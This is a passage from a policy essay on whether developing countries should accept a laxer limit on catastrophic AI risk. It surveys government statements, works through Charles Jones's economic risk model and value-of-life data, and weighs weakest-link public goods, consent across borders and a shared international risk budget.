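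Most of this money would build AI rather than make it safe, whereas climate finance helps poorer states carry out the treaty. A Global Fund on AI that bought computers for universities in Dakar would be good development policy, but it would not directly help Senegal comply with a risk limit. The G77 came closer to the climate model in its statement to the Dialogue, where it called transparency, human oversight and other safeguards essential and said countries would need concrete support to apply them. The South Centre likewise wants developing countries to have institutions that can "test, evaluate and verify AI systems". Both requests are compatible with a single risk limit under which countries carry different burdens.

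Access to technology can also affect the risk directly. In May the G77 said that measures restricting technology flows "must be carefully examined" because they could widen the gap between countries. Export controls on advanced chips are one such measure, and they also reduce the number of places where somebody could train a frontier model. A government can therefore ask for something that raises the danger without asking for a laxer limit, and perhaps without intending to raise it.

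Hardly anyone has asked for later deadlines. Costa Rica's representative proposed that countries agree on common terms, risk categories, documents and incident reports, and then "sequence implementation according to their institutional capacity". The delay would apply to procedures that need trained staff. She didn't propose giving a country with a weak regulator extra years to permit a dangerous model, and she warned that respect for national context "must not become an excuse" for failing to compare evidence or recognise each other's safeguards.

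Developing countries' governments come closest to agreeing when they ask for a say in AI rules. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the General Assembly that AI must have "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". According to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026), the Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister made much the same point to the Security Council, objecting to standards that developing countries "did not adequately participate in shaping". Costa Rica's representative said the problem begins with the evidence, because the countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks are measured and which tests count. This is a better argument than the general appeal to fairness, because a state that has no part in designing the tests can't check whether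 they cover the dangers it fears or work in its languages.

The New Delhi Declaration, which governments agreed at India's AI summit in February 2026, mainly concerns cost and access. Its premise is that countries should share AI equitably, according to The National's *The New Delhi Declaration will help the Global South fight AI colonialism* (2026), an editorial that welcomed it. Its 86 signatories, including the United States and China, called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI but made no concrete commitment to regulate it, as Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reported. Because the declaration sets no limits on AI, it doesn't show whether the signatories would want exemptions from such limits.

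China's government has also emphasised access. At the Dialogue, its ambassador, Jia Guide, defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without having to take sides, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026). This definition protects a country's freedom to buy both Chinese and American models, but sets no limit on how dangerous those models may be.

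The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, written by a mainly Chinese group of experts, goes further into safety. It came out in November 2025, before the conference's report on frontier AI. The group treats climate governance as one of several models and cites the 1992 convention, Kyoto and Paris in its notes. It wants to borrow the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, with its regular scientific assessments, but not the division of duties between rich and poor states. The group recommends that countries cooperate to suspend hazardous research or halt a dangerous deployment when they identify a catastrophic risk. It also warns that a regulatory gap in any one country could become a risk for the whole world. It calls this the "barrel effect", after the Chinese saying that a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest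 plank allows.

### Whether any government wants a laxer limit

Argentina comes closest to being an exception. President Javier Milei promised the General Assembly that his government would "not regulate preemptively", and he offered limited liability to companies that operate AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. This amounts to a looser national rule, and if an agent caused damage abroad, the victims could be left with much of the loss. But Milei based his case on the freedom to innovate, not on Argentina's poverty or its small share in creating the danger. He objects to such regulation in general, so he would presumably also oppose it in a rich country such as Germany.

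Nigeria's case is less clear. Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering the president's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," and pointed to the uses of AI in health, education and farming. The word "paranoia" suggests that his government thinks the risk is smaller than others claim, though the statement could also be read as a willingness to run a higher risk for the sake of those benefits. A government that believes a catastrophe is very unlikely can sign a strict limit on catastrophic risk and expect its companies to meet it, but it would dispute how others measure the risk.

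India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said each nation has the right to develop "its own models and deployment strategies" in line with national goals. This could include a right to set its own safety limit, or could equally mean a right to run Indian models in Indian hospitals under whatever safety rules the world agrees on. Jaishankar didn't say which he meant in the passage that Jahangir and Hendrix quote.

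Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his government took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He worried that a few countries or companies would use a slowdown to control who gets the technology. A year earlier, Pakistan's defence minister had asked for international law to "fully govern" the development and use of AI, according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*. Together, these statements don't seem to ask for a Pakistani exemption. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, wanted a UN convention on AI, which would presumably bind Türkiye too.

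As in the dispute over 1.5°C, a country's income is a poor predictor of its government's position on AI risk. The United States is rich and has several frontier developers, but the most dismissive remarks about the danger came from its president, Donald Trump. He has called the risks of AI a "hoax" and told the General Assembly that people had exaggerated them as they had exaggerated climate change.

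In the statements described here, none of these governments asked for poorer states to have a higher limit on catastrophic risk because they are poor, and neither did the G77, the South Centre or the two coalitions. This is good evidence of what developing countries have prioritised in joint positions, since a demand that mattered to many of them would probably appear there. It is weaker evidence about individual governments. The chair of the General Assembly debate counted 128 delegations that raised AI, and those not covered here may have said something different, as may officials in private talks.

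A more serious reason not to read much into the silence is that governments that have hardly discussed catastrophic risk can't be expected to say how much of it they would accept. The G77's four statements don't mention engineered viruses or systems that escape human control. In May the group said that voluntary approaches were not enough for "systemic risks", and went on to name discrimination, bias and exclusion. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) say in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* that policymakers in Asia and the Pacific are so busy keeping up with foreign technology that they have "barely moved the needle" on catastrophic and existential risk. The Dialogue's co-chairs did not include a limit on catastrophic risk among their four areas of emerging agreement, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists as the promise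 of AI for development, the divides between countries, human rights, and international cooperation.

As far as the record shows, developing states and their advocates have asked for help, access and a voice, but not for a laxer limit on catastrophic risk. This doesn't mean they would accept a strict limit. Some might object if it could keep a useful medical model out of their hospitals. The philosophical and economic case for letting them decide differently also doesn't depend on whether any government has made it.

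### How "policy space" could defend a laxer limit

"Policy space" is a term from trade diplomacy for a government's freedom to choose its own development policies within its international commitments. The G77 asked for it in May and July, and the South Centre wants it for "innovation and testing of governance approaches". Neither defined how far it would extend in AI.

Suppose a treaty banned the release of any model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and a government wanted to license such a model because it was also an excellent medical adviser. The government could cite the G77 in its defence. In May the group said that AI governance should "support, rather than constrain, development pathways", and the government could argue that the ban constrains its development. The group also called for "a risk analysis by countries" based on the principles of UNESCO, the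 UN's agency for education and science. The government could do its own analysis, conclude that the lives saved outweigh the danger, and claim the right to decide. If other states protested, it could describe the licence as one of the tests of a new governance approach that the South Centre wants to allow.

This would stretch the texts a long way. UNESCO's principles for AI include doing no harm, so a government could hardly cite them to justify endangering its neighbours. The G77 asked for "adequate safeguards" in the same May statement, and in July it said it was essential to respect international law, which includes the duty to prevent serious harm to other states. But the G77 didn't say which should prevail when a safeguard hinders development, and a government that wanted the looser reading would take advantage of that.

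The vagueness is probably useful to the G77, which has to find words that suit China, India and the Maldives. None of them gives up anything by promising policy space while no limit exists. Once a limit existed, the loose reading would benefit China most, as would any exemption for all developing states. To rely on it, China would have to disregard its own experts' warning about the shortest plank.

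A treaty could keep most of what the G77 wants by defining what policy space covers. Each state could decide whether to enforce the limit through a licensing agency or the criminal courts, which of the permitted models to subsidise, and how to use them in schools and clinics, but it could not allow a model above the limit on its territory. The G77 has not had to say whether it would agree to this, because the New Delhi Declaration is voluntary and the Dialogue produced only a summary by its co-chairs. The second Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027.

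## The case for letting poorer states accept more risk

A government could defend a laxer AI limit without citing climate law or asking for policy space. It could say that its people stand to gain more from AI than richer people do, and therefore have reason to accept more danger. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. How much risk is acceptable depends on what people gain by taking it.
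2. AI could add more to the welfare of poorer people than to that of richer people.
3. Each people may weigh the risk against the gain for itself.
4. Poorer states may therefore tolerate more risk from AI than richer states do.

This conclusion concerns only how much risk poorer states might tolerate. A government that wanted a laxer limit would also have to justify endangering people in other states, who would have no say in its decision.

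### Why the argument has force

Medicine already applies the first premise. Doctors give dying patients drugs that are too toxic for anyone with a mild illness. In 1999 the maker of the first rotavirus vaccine withdrew it from the American market because it caused a dangerous blockage of the bowel in roughly 1 in 10,000 infants. Rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, killed a few dozen American children a year, so the withdrawal made sense there. In poorer countries it killed several hundred thousand children a year, and the vaccine would probably have saved far more of them than it harmed. But their health ministers could hardly recommend a vaccine that Americans had rejected, and safer ones took years to arrive.

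Supporters of faster AI can make a similar complaint. The UN estimates that nearly five million children die before the age of five each year, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa and southern Asia, and often from treatable illnesses. If better AI led to a malaria vaccine sooner, or gave competent medical advice in villages without a doctor, each year of delay would mean more deaths. These children are dying now, whereas the catastrophe that a strict limit is meant to prevent might never happen.

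The third premise appeals to self-government. Malawi's parliament decides how fast people may drive and which medicines pharmacies may sell. It answers to parents whose children die of malaria, while regulators in Brussels and Washington do not. Richer countries also built their wealth with coal mines, chemical works and early nuclear reactors that they would not license today, and no foreign government stopped them.

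### Jones's stopping rule

*The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper by the Stanford economist Charles Jones that was published in an economics journal in 2024, offers a simple way to work out how much more risk a poorer state should accept. Jones imagines a society that can choose how long to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption at a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption per person has grown from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the society has survived with probability e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume c forever.

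The society chooses T to make its expected welfare as high as possible. That welfare is proportional to e^(−δT) × u(c), where u(c) is the welfare a person gets from consuming c, and death counts as zero. Running the AI a little longer costs δ × u(c), the added chance of losing everything. It brings g × c × u′(c), the extra consumption multiplied by the welfare from one more unit of it. The gain is larger than the cost as long as

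u(c) / (c × u′(c)) < g / δ

The left-hand side is v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. The society should therefore continue while v is below growth, g, divided by annual risk, and stop when the two are equal. The break-even risk, the highest annual risk worth taking, is g divided by v.

For the United States, Jones puts the value of a year of life at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. He assumes that AI would bring growth of 10 per cent a year, five times the American average over the past 150 years. The break-even risk is then about 1.7 per cent a year.

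The value of v is lower in a poorer country because a person with little gets more welfare from an extra dollar and, on this model, loses less by dying. How much lower depends on the shape of u. A 1 per cent rise in consumption adds the same welfare at every income if utility is logarithmic, but ten times as much for someone with a tenth of the consumption if risk aversion is 2. If c is consumption relative to the American level, Jones's formulas become v = 6 + ln c with logarithmic utility and v = 7c − 1 with a risk aversion of 2.

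Jones writes that people in the poorest countries would be "more willing to undertake gambles with their lives", but he doesn't calculate by how much. His formulas give these figures for 10 per cent growth:

| Consumption per person | v, log utility | Break-even risk per year | v, risk aversion of 2 | Break-even risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American level | 6 | 1.7% | 6 | 1.7% |
| Half of it | 5.3 | 1.9% | 2.5 | 4% |
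| A tenth of it | 3.7 | 2.7% | −0.3 | None, because life has a negative value |

These figures show how the argument works, not how much risk any country should accept. Jones says that the risk levels he uses, 1 and 2 per cent a year, are "completely made up", and nobody knows whether AI will bring 10 per cent growth to anyone. The model also assumes that one population gets all the growth and bears all the risk, which would not be true if a licence granted by Kenya endangered Malawians.

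Still, on these figures, two countries could look at the same technology and reasonably disagree. Suppose the risk is 2 per cent a year and utility is logarithmic. Growth divided by risk is then 5. Americans should stop at once, because their v is already 6. A country with a tenth of their consumption should carry on for about 13 years, until its v reaches 5. Its people would then consume 37 per cent of what Americans consume now, and would have accepted a 23 per cent chance of extinction along the way. A government that defended a laxer limit in this way would have to give it up as the country grew richer.

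The choice of utility curve can matter more than the difference between countries. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, Jones finds that Americans with log utility should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to consume 55 times as much. With a risk aversion of 2, they should accept only a 4 per cent chance for the same gain. An American and a Kenyan economist could agree on every fact about AI and still differ by this much because they chose different curves.

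### Where the extra tolerance comes from

With log utility, 10 per cent growth adds as much welfare in the poorer country as in the richer one. The poorer country accepts more risk only because its people have less welfare to lose when they die. This argument differs from the second premise, that poorer people would gain more. It is also much less attractive, since few governments would want to tell their citizens that they can take bigger risks because their lives are worse.

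With a risk aversion of 2, the gains are larger for poorer people, but the formula fails for those who would gain most. Below a seventh of American consumption, or roughly $5,700 a year, v is negative, which would mean that people are better off dead. Billions of people live on less than that and want to go on living, so the fault is in the formula, which Jones fitted to the American value of life.

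Jones mentions a partial correction from the economist Sherwin Rosen, who argued that v may have a minimum of 1, because a person should value a year of life at least as highly as what she consumes in it. The break-even risk could then never exceed the growth rate. But v would be at that minimum for anyone consuming less than about $11,400 a year, so under the rule Malawi should accept a 10 per cent chance of annihilation every year in return for 10 per cent growth.

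### Lives saved

In Jones's second model, AI can lower the death rate as well as raise consumption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With AI, growth rises to 10 per cent, but society must first take a one-time risk that everyone dies. If risk aversion is 2 and v is 6, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent for the faster growth alone, and up to 29 per cent if AI also halves the death rate. The limit is higher in the second case because extra consumption is worth less and less to people who already have plenty, whereas a longer life directly offsets the chance of an early death.

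The same equation gives a country with half of American consumption a maximum acceptable risk of 10 per cent if AI only speeds up growth, about twice the American figure. If AI also halves the death rate, the maximum is 33 per cent, close to the American 29, so being poorer then makes little difference. If the poorer country starts with a death rate of 1.6 per cent and AI halves it, the maximum rises to 39 per cent. Present deaths from disease that AI could prevent are therefore a better reason for differing tolerances than low consumption.

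The halved death rate is a very generous assumption, however. In Jones's model, it means people live for 200 years instead of 100. A government should also ask how much of the improvement requires it to accept more risk, since a malaria vaccine developed with AI in Boston would work just as well in Lilongwe.

Jones gives two other reasons for caution. It may be better to wait while researchers make the AI safer, and his model treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, although many people think extinction would be much worse. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses the same kind of utility curve, also warns that in such models one person's willingness to trade consumption now for consumption later determines how much extinction risk humanity should accept. Nobody has shown that a preference about saving is a sound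 basis for that decision.

### What people pay to be safer

Studies of what people pay for safety offer a partial test of the model. Economists express the results as the value of a statistical life, which is the total a group would pay to prevent one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $600 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, that value is $6 million. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* puts the average at $107,000 in low-income countries, $420,000 in lower-middle-income countries, $1.2 million in upper-middle-income countries and $6.4 million in high-income countries.

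These figures support differing tolerances less strongly than they appear to, because poorer people also have less to gain in dollars from growth. Under Jones's rule, poorer countries have a higher break-even risk only if the value of life falls faster than income does. This requires an income elasticity above 1, meaning that the value of life rises by more than 1 per cent when income rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is exactly 1, a year of life is worth the same number of years of consumption in Malawi as in the United States, and both countries have the same break-even risk.

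The evidence doesn't settle whether the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL) is above one. OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, which draws on 276 studies from 49 countries, gives a central estimate of about 1.1, with a confidence interval from 0.67 to 1.55. For a country with a tenth of American consumption and 10 per cent growth, an elasticity of 1.1 implies a break-even risk of about 2.1 per cent a year, slightly above the American figure of 1.7 per cent. The top of the interval implies 5.9 per cent, while the bottom implies 0.8 per cent, which would mean that poorer people should accept less than half the risk that Americans do.

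Estimates for poorer countries alone are a little more favourable to the argument. The OECD finds elasticities between 1.16 and 2.14 in its low- and middle-income groups. But *Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, which uses surveys of what people would pay, estimates about 1.0 in lower-income countries and 0.55 in richer ones. Most of the underlying studies come from high- and middle-income countries, so the evidence is thinnest for the poorest people. The studies also tend to concern small personal dangers, such as accidents at work, and people's choices about those may be weak evidence of their attitude to a national catastrophe.

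A more basic objection is that willingness to pay depends on ability to pay. A mother in Malawi may love her children as much as a mother in Ohio does and still spend almost nothing on smoke alarms, because she has less money and needs it for food. In 1991 Lawrence Summers, then the World Bank's chief economist, signed an internal memo arguing that polluting industries should move to the countries with the lowest wages, because illness and death there cost least in lost earnings. Summers later said the passage was ironic. A government that inferred from the $107,000 figure that its people should face more danger from AI would be making much the same argument in earnest.

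A mother who can't afford both food and a smoke alarm is right to buy food first, and a law that made her buy the alarm instead would leave her worse off. Respect for poorer people includes respect for how they spend their money. Richer states therefore shouldn't impose expensive precautions on poorer ones without paying for them. But the mother's choice doesn't justify exposing her family to a new danger because they couldn't afford to pay to be rid of it. If a country would accept more risk because it lacks money, a transfer of money can remove that reason.

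### How much poorer countries stand to gain

The second premise also depends on how much poorer countries will benefit from AI, and most recent estimates put their benefits below those of richer countries. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, estimates that AI will raise world output by between 1.3 and nearly 4 per cent over a decade. The United States gains most, at 5.6 per cent in the high scenario. Advanced economies as a group gain about twice as much as low-income countries. In a scenario where poorer countries have limited access to AI, the United States gains more than three times as much as low-income countries. Better education, infrastructure and institutions would narrow the gap but not close it.

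In its *World Development Report 2026*, the World Bank is more hopeful about what AI could do for poorer countries, but it also expects productivity gains to be more than twice as large in advanced economies on current trends. In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth in the 2020s from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent a year in advanced economies, and from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent in developing ones. Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues likewise find in *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* that generative AI will probably help advanced economies more in the near term.

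The pattern exists because today's AI mainly helps with office work, while more people in poorer countries farm, trade in markets or work with their hands. They also have less access to computers. According to the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026), low-income countries have less than 0.1 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity and account for less than 1 per cent of ChatGPT use.

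Such differences can reverse the result of Jones's rule. In the World Bank's optimistic scenario, AI adds 2.4 percentage points to annual growth in advanced economies and 0.8 points in developing ones. With log utility, the break-even risk is then 0.4 per cent a year at the American level of consumption and about 0.2 per cent at a tenth of it. The poorer country should accept about half as much risk, because its smaller growth gain outweighs its lower v. With a risk aversion of 2, only countries below about 43 per cent of American consumption should accept more risk than the United States.

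A supporter of the argument could answer that these forecasts concern AI much like today's, while the argument is about far more powerful systems. Nobody, they could add, proposes to risk a catastrophe for an extra 0.8 points of growth. Jones himself thinks AI is most likely to be dangerous in the world where it brings enormous gains. The World Bank's scenarios give this reply some support. If AI learns to do manual work, it could affect more than half of jobs in low- and middle-income countries by 2035, compared with a quarter under moderate progress. Firms the Bank surveyed in developing countries expect rapid AI progress to raise their productivity by 21 per cent on average, while American firms expect 8 per cent.

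But AI may eliminate some of the jobs it could affect, and what firms expect may not happen. The World Bank also attributes about two-thirds of the present gap in productivity gains to wider adoption of AI in advanced economies. A poorer country can raise adoption by connecting more people to electricity and the internet, which involves no risk of catastrophe.

### Using AI and building it

A country can benefit from AI without developing the most advanced systems itself. The World Bank distinguishes between adopting existing tools, adapting them to local needs, and advancing the frontier by building leading models. It recommends the first two for nearly all countries. The largest American technology companies expect to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than the annual output of most developing countries. Of about 3,600 AI-related start-ups in low- and middle-income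 countries, fewer than 1 per cent say they work on advancing AI. The World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, says in the bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) that these countries "do not need large models or big data centers".

The tools with the best results so far are modest ones:

- In Ghana, a mathematics tutor that works by text message on basic phones gave pupils nearly a full year of extra learning in eight months. It cost about five dollars per pupil.
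- A phone program called Nuru diagnosed diseased leaves better than agricultural advisers did, and it works without an internet connection.
- In India, a program that listens to coughs correctly flagged 9 in 10 people when screening for tuberculosis.
- In a randomised trial across 40 Kenyan health facilities, mothers who used a chatbot learned more about health and sought care more often.

A limit on catastrophic capabilities would not restrict any of these tools, and loosening it would not remove the practical obstacles to using them. About a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack regular electricity, and nearly nine in ten 10-year-olds there can't read a simple text. Imported systems also fail in unfamiliar conditions. One tool that screens for diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of nurses' images because of the lighting in the clinics.

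The gain to use in Jones's rule is therefore only the growth a country would lose under the common limit. Suppose AI could add 0.8 percentage points to a poorer country's growth, and tools permitted under the common limit would provide 0.7 of them. The laxer limit would then add only 0.1 points. With log utility and consumption at a tenth of the American level, that gain justifies an extra risk of about 0.03 per cent a year, or 1 in 3,700. The table's figure of 2.7 per cent would apply only if the common limit prevented all of the 10 per cent growth.

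A country's ability to use AI depends partly on who builds it, though. Developers usually make small tools by adapting large models, and they can do so freely only if someone has published the weights. The World Bank reports that the share of notable new models with open weights has fallen steadily since 2020. A strict limit on risk could speed up this decline by forbidding the publication of the most capable models, and entrepreneurs in Accra would then depend on whatever access foreign companies chose to sell them. Foreign developers may also neglect diseases that hardly exist in rich countries. A poorer state that cannot build AI itself has little influence over either problem.

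These are good reasons for a poorer state to demand access to models, or a say in what research they are used for, but weaker reasons for allowing riskier development at home. Most poorer states have no developer that could use the permission, and a foreign company that moved there to use it would have no particular reason to work on malaria.

### Who receives the gains

A company of that kind might also send most of its profits home. The World Bank finds that a few countries capture most of the value in AI, and most of the leading listed companies are American or Chinese. Even within rich regions, owners of capital seem to gain at the expense of workers. In the European Union, each doubling of a region's AI innovation is associated with a fall of 0.6 to 1.6 per cent in workers' share of income. If half of the extra income from a laxer limit left the country as profit, the growth that counts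 in Jones's rule would halve, and so would the break-even risk.

Profits are a poor measure of what users gain. A firm may earn almost nothing from a five-dollar AI tutor that gives a pupil the equivalent of a year of schooling. The price of using large language models has also fallen considerably. A government could gain more by taxing a foreign developer or asking for free access for its hospitals in return for a licence. But a company looking for permissive rules can compare offers from several governments, so a small, poor state will usually have little bargaining power.

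### Who decides for those at risk

The third premise is about a people's choice, but in practice a government makes that choice. The people who would benefit from hosting a frontier developer, such as ministers, landowners and engineers in the capital, may be a tiny part of the population at risk. Even simple tools can favour those already doing well. An AI adviser provided to small businesses in Kenya through WhatsApp helped only those that had been performing well beforehand. AI also strengthens the state in its dealings with citizens, as the World Bank observes, so an authoritarian government may want a powerful system for reasons that its citizens would not share.

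This objection can't apply only to poor countries. Richer governments also impose risks on people who voted against them, and the companies that build frontier AI in California have never asked Californians for permission. If a democratic government in Ghana or Malawi put the question to its parliament, its decision would be at least as legitimate as those of richer governments and AI companies. Saying that only richer people can consent through their institutions would be the sort of condescension that the third premise rightly rejects.

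Consent is legitimate only if people know what they are consenting to, but most poorer states have no evaluators of their own. A parliament's only estimate of the danger would often come from the developer, which wants the licence.

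## Whether catastrophic risk can be divided between states

The main objection to a laxer AI limit for poorer states is that one state can't take on more catastrophic risk without imposing it on everyone else. A parliament can accept a danger on behalf of its own citizens, but if the danger crosses borders, its decision also exposes people who never elected it. The objection is largely right about the harm, but less clearly right about the probability of harm, since states could in principle each take a share of an agreed total.

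### Local harms, added harms and weakest links

Some dangers are easy to divide between states. If a tank leaks at a chemical plant in Ghana, people near the plant fall ill, but nobody in Germany is worse off. Carbon emissions cross borders, but because they add up, one country's cuts can offset another's increase.

Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) classifies public goods, which benefit people whether or not they have paid, by how individual contributions combine. Under the summation rule, the contributions add up. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contribution provides, or X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). If ten farmers each maintain a stretch of the dyke around an island, the island floods when the water rises above the lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look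 for the same vaccine and one success is enough.

Hirshleifer found that people neglect a public good much less under the weakest-link rule than under the summation rule. A farmer who lets his stretch of dyke sink floods his own fields too, however high his neighbours build theirs.

Smallpox eradication is the standard example from world politics. Barrett (2004), in *Eradication versus control*, points out that a country can eliminate a disease within its borders, but that eradication requires elimination everywhere. Each country has to immunise a minimum share of its people, equal to 1 − 1/R₀, where R₀ is the number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. The share is about 83 per cent for polio, whose R₀ is about 6, and can be above 92 per cent for measles, whose R₀ can exceed 12. A high world average isn't enough if one country falls short. Botswana had already eliminated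 smallpox when the virus came back from South Africa (Barrett, *Global Disease Eradication*).

Barrett is less optimistic than Hirshleifer about such problems. Once every other country has eliminated a disease, the last one imports fewer infections and so gains less from vaccinating. Because it counts only its own gain, it may not eliminate the disease, even though doing so would benefit the whole world.

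Smallpox eradication nearly failed for lack of money. Barrett estimated its benefits at about 90 times its costs, then raised the figure to more than 400 in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007). Yet the World Health Organization approved the first budget by only two votes, and for seven years cash donations totaled less than $200,000 a year. Some countries could not have eliminated the virus without help from others.

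The smallpox campaign differentiated only the burden. Poorer countries could receive vaccine, money and staff from abroad, but every country had to eliminate the disease. Countries could stop vaccinating after the last natural case, in Somalia in 1977, whereas a limit on AI would have to hold every year, in every state with a developer, for as long as anyone could build a dangerous system.

### The indivisibility objection

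Applied to AI, the objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A catastrophe caused by frontier AI would harm people in every state.
2. Any frontier developer could cause one.
3. The laxest limit therefore sets the level of risk for the whole world.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, apply weakest-link theory to AI in much this way. They compare unsafe development with an infectious disease, which starts in one place and crosses borders, and recommend basic safety measures and monitoring wherever anyone develops or uses AI. They also take seriously developing countries' fear that safety rules will slow their access to AI, and compare it with the fear that produced CBDR in the climate talks. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome*, open by quoting Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who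 wrote more bluntly that global AI governance is "only as good as the worst governed country, company, or technology".

The first premise is true of human extinction and nearly true of a severe pandemic, but much less true of most cyberattacks. The second needs qualifying, since developers differ in what they build and how well they guard it. But a single failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe, so it is reasonable to ask how the risks from separate developers combine.

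Suppose each developer has some probability p of causing a global catastrophe in a given year, and that their failures are independent. The world gets through the year only if every developer does. The chance of that is the product of (1 − p) over all developers, so the total risk is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The table shows what the formula gives for some invented risks.

| Annual risk from each developer | Total annual risk |
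|---|---|
| Five at 0.1% | 0.50% |
| Four at 0.1% and one at 2% | 2.39% |
| Four at zero and one at 2% | 2.00% |
| Four at 0.05% and one at 0.3% | 0.50% |

When one of five careful developers becomes careless, the total risk rises almost fivefold. If the other four then shut down, it falls only from 2.39 to 2 per cent. A country that had closed its laboratories at great cost would have made its people only slightly safer.

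The conclusion is still too strong. When each state's probability of causing a catastrophe is small and independent of the others, the total probability is almost exactly their sum, so it follows Hirshleifer's summation rule, as carbon emissions do. The laxest limit accounts for most of the total risk only when it is far laxer than the rest. Caution in Germany reduces the chance that a catastrophe begins there and lowers the world's total risk by about the same amount, even though it can't stop a catastrophe that begins in Kenya.

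### The problem of consent

Even a small addition to the total risk raises a moral problem, because a state can impose most of it on people who have no vote there. Suppose a state has 82 million people, 1 per cent of the world's population, and its laxer limit adds 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of a catastrophe that would kill a tenth of the people in every country. That adds 820,000 expected deaths a year, about 8,200 at home and 812,000 (99 per cent) abroad.

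A government that thinks only of its own citizens will ignore most of this harm. Gan (2026) describes the same problem among companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all of them, but each considers only its own loss when it decides how fast to develop AI. The gap between one party's loss and the total loss can be much wider between states. For a country with a tenth of American consumption, Jones's break-even risk is 2.7 per cent a year. That would fall to about 0.03 per cent if 99 per cent of those at risk were equally poor people abroad who gained nothing, and their losses were counted too.

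Benefits can cross borders too. A vaccine invented under a laxer limit in Kenya might save children in Malawi, and a fair calculation would include that benefit. But the benefit would not entitle Kenya to impose the risk on Malawi without its consent. A patient may take a toxic drug for her own illness, but she may not put it in the town's water supply without asking her neighbours, even if it would do some of them good.

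The same reasoning condemns much of what richer countries already do. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's people, so a global catastrophe that began in California would kill mostly foreigners, who never consented to the risk. Blomquist and colleagues observe that most of the risks may originate in a few countries while the consequences affect everyone. A Kenyan minister could fairly ask why foreigners' consent became so important only when Kenya wanted to build frontier AI.

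The answer to the minister is that the United States should need consent too, which states could give through a treaty. If Malawi's government agreed that Kenyan developers might run a higher risk, perhaps in return for payment or access to the developers' models, it could hardly complain later that Kenya had imposed the risk on it. This kind of consent is imperfect. Some governments don't represent their citizens, and a poor state may sign because a donor insists. States that stay out of the treaty would bear the risk without having agreed to anything. The need for consent therefore rules out a laxer limit that a state grants itself, but not necessarily one that all other states have accepted.

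### Sharing out a risk budget

A supporter of differentiated limits could argue that states can divide the permitted probability of a catastrophe even though they can't divide the harm. States could agree on a risk budget, a cap on the total risk from all developers together, and share it out unequally. Nobody seems to have made this argument about dividing AI risk between states, so this is a reconstruction.

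Suppose the budget is 0.5 per cent a year. Five developers at 0.1 per cent each would use all of it. So would four established developers at 0.05 per cent each and one latecomer at 0.3 per cent, as the last row of the table shows. Because the established developers have halved their own risk, the latecomer can run six times the risk of each of them without putting a farmer in Malawi in more danger than under the equal split.

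This is the best reply to the indivisibility objection, because it shows that one state can have a laxer limit without raising the danger for anyone. It also gives poorer states an argument that they have in climate law but would otherwise lack for AI. Past AI risk doesn't reduce the allowance for future risk, but an annual cap makes each year's allowance scarce. If American and Chinese developers use nearly all of it, latecomers can say that others have taken their share.

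*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring the risks of AI systems, sets out a risk budget on a smaller scale, within a single organisation. It gives separate allowances to the organisation's datasets, hardware and models and requires the total to stay within a limit. The organisation can move these allowances around as it likes, whereas states would have to bargain over theirs.

Space scientists once divided a risk between nations. In the 1960s they worried that microbes on spacecraft might spread on Mars before anyone had looked for native life. COSPAR, the international Committee on Space Research, capped the total probability of contaminating the planet at 1 in 1,000 for the whole period of exploration. Each spacefaring nation received a fraction of this, according to the National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006). *The Probabilistic Structure of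 Planetary Contamination Models* (Harrison and North, 1973) describes how a NASA official then set a maximum for each American mission.

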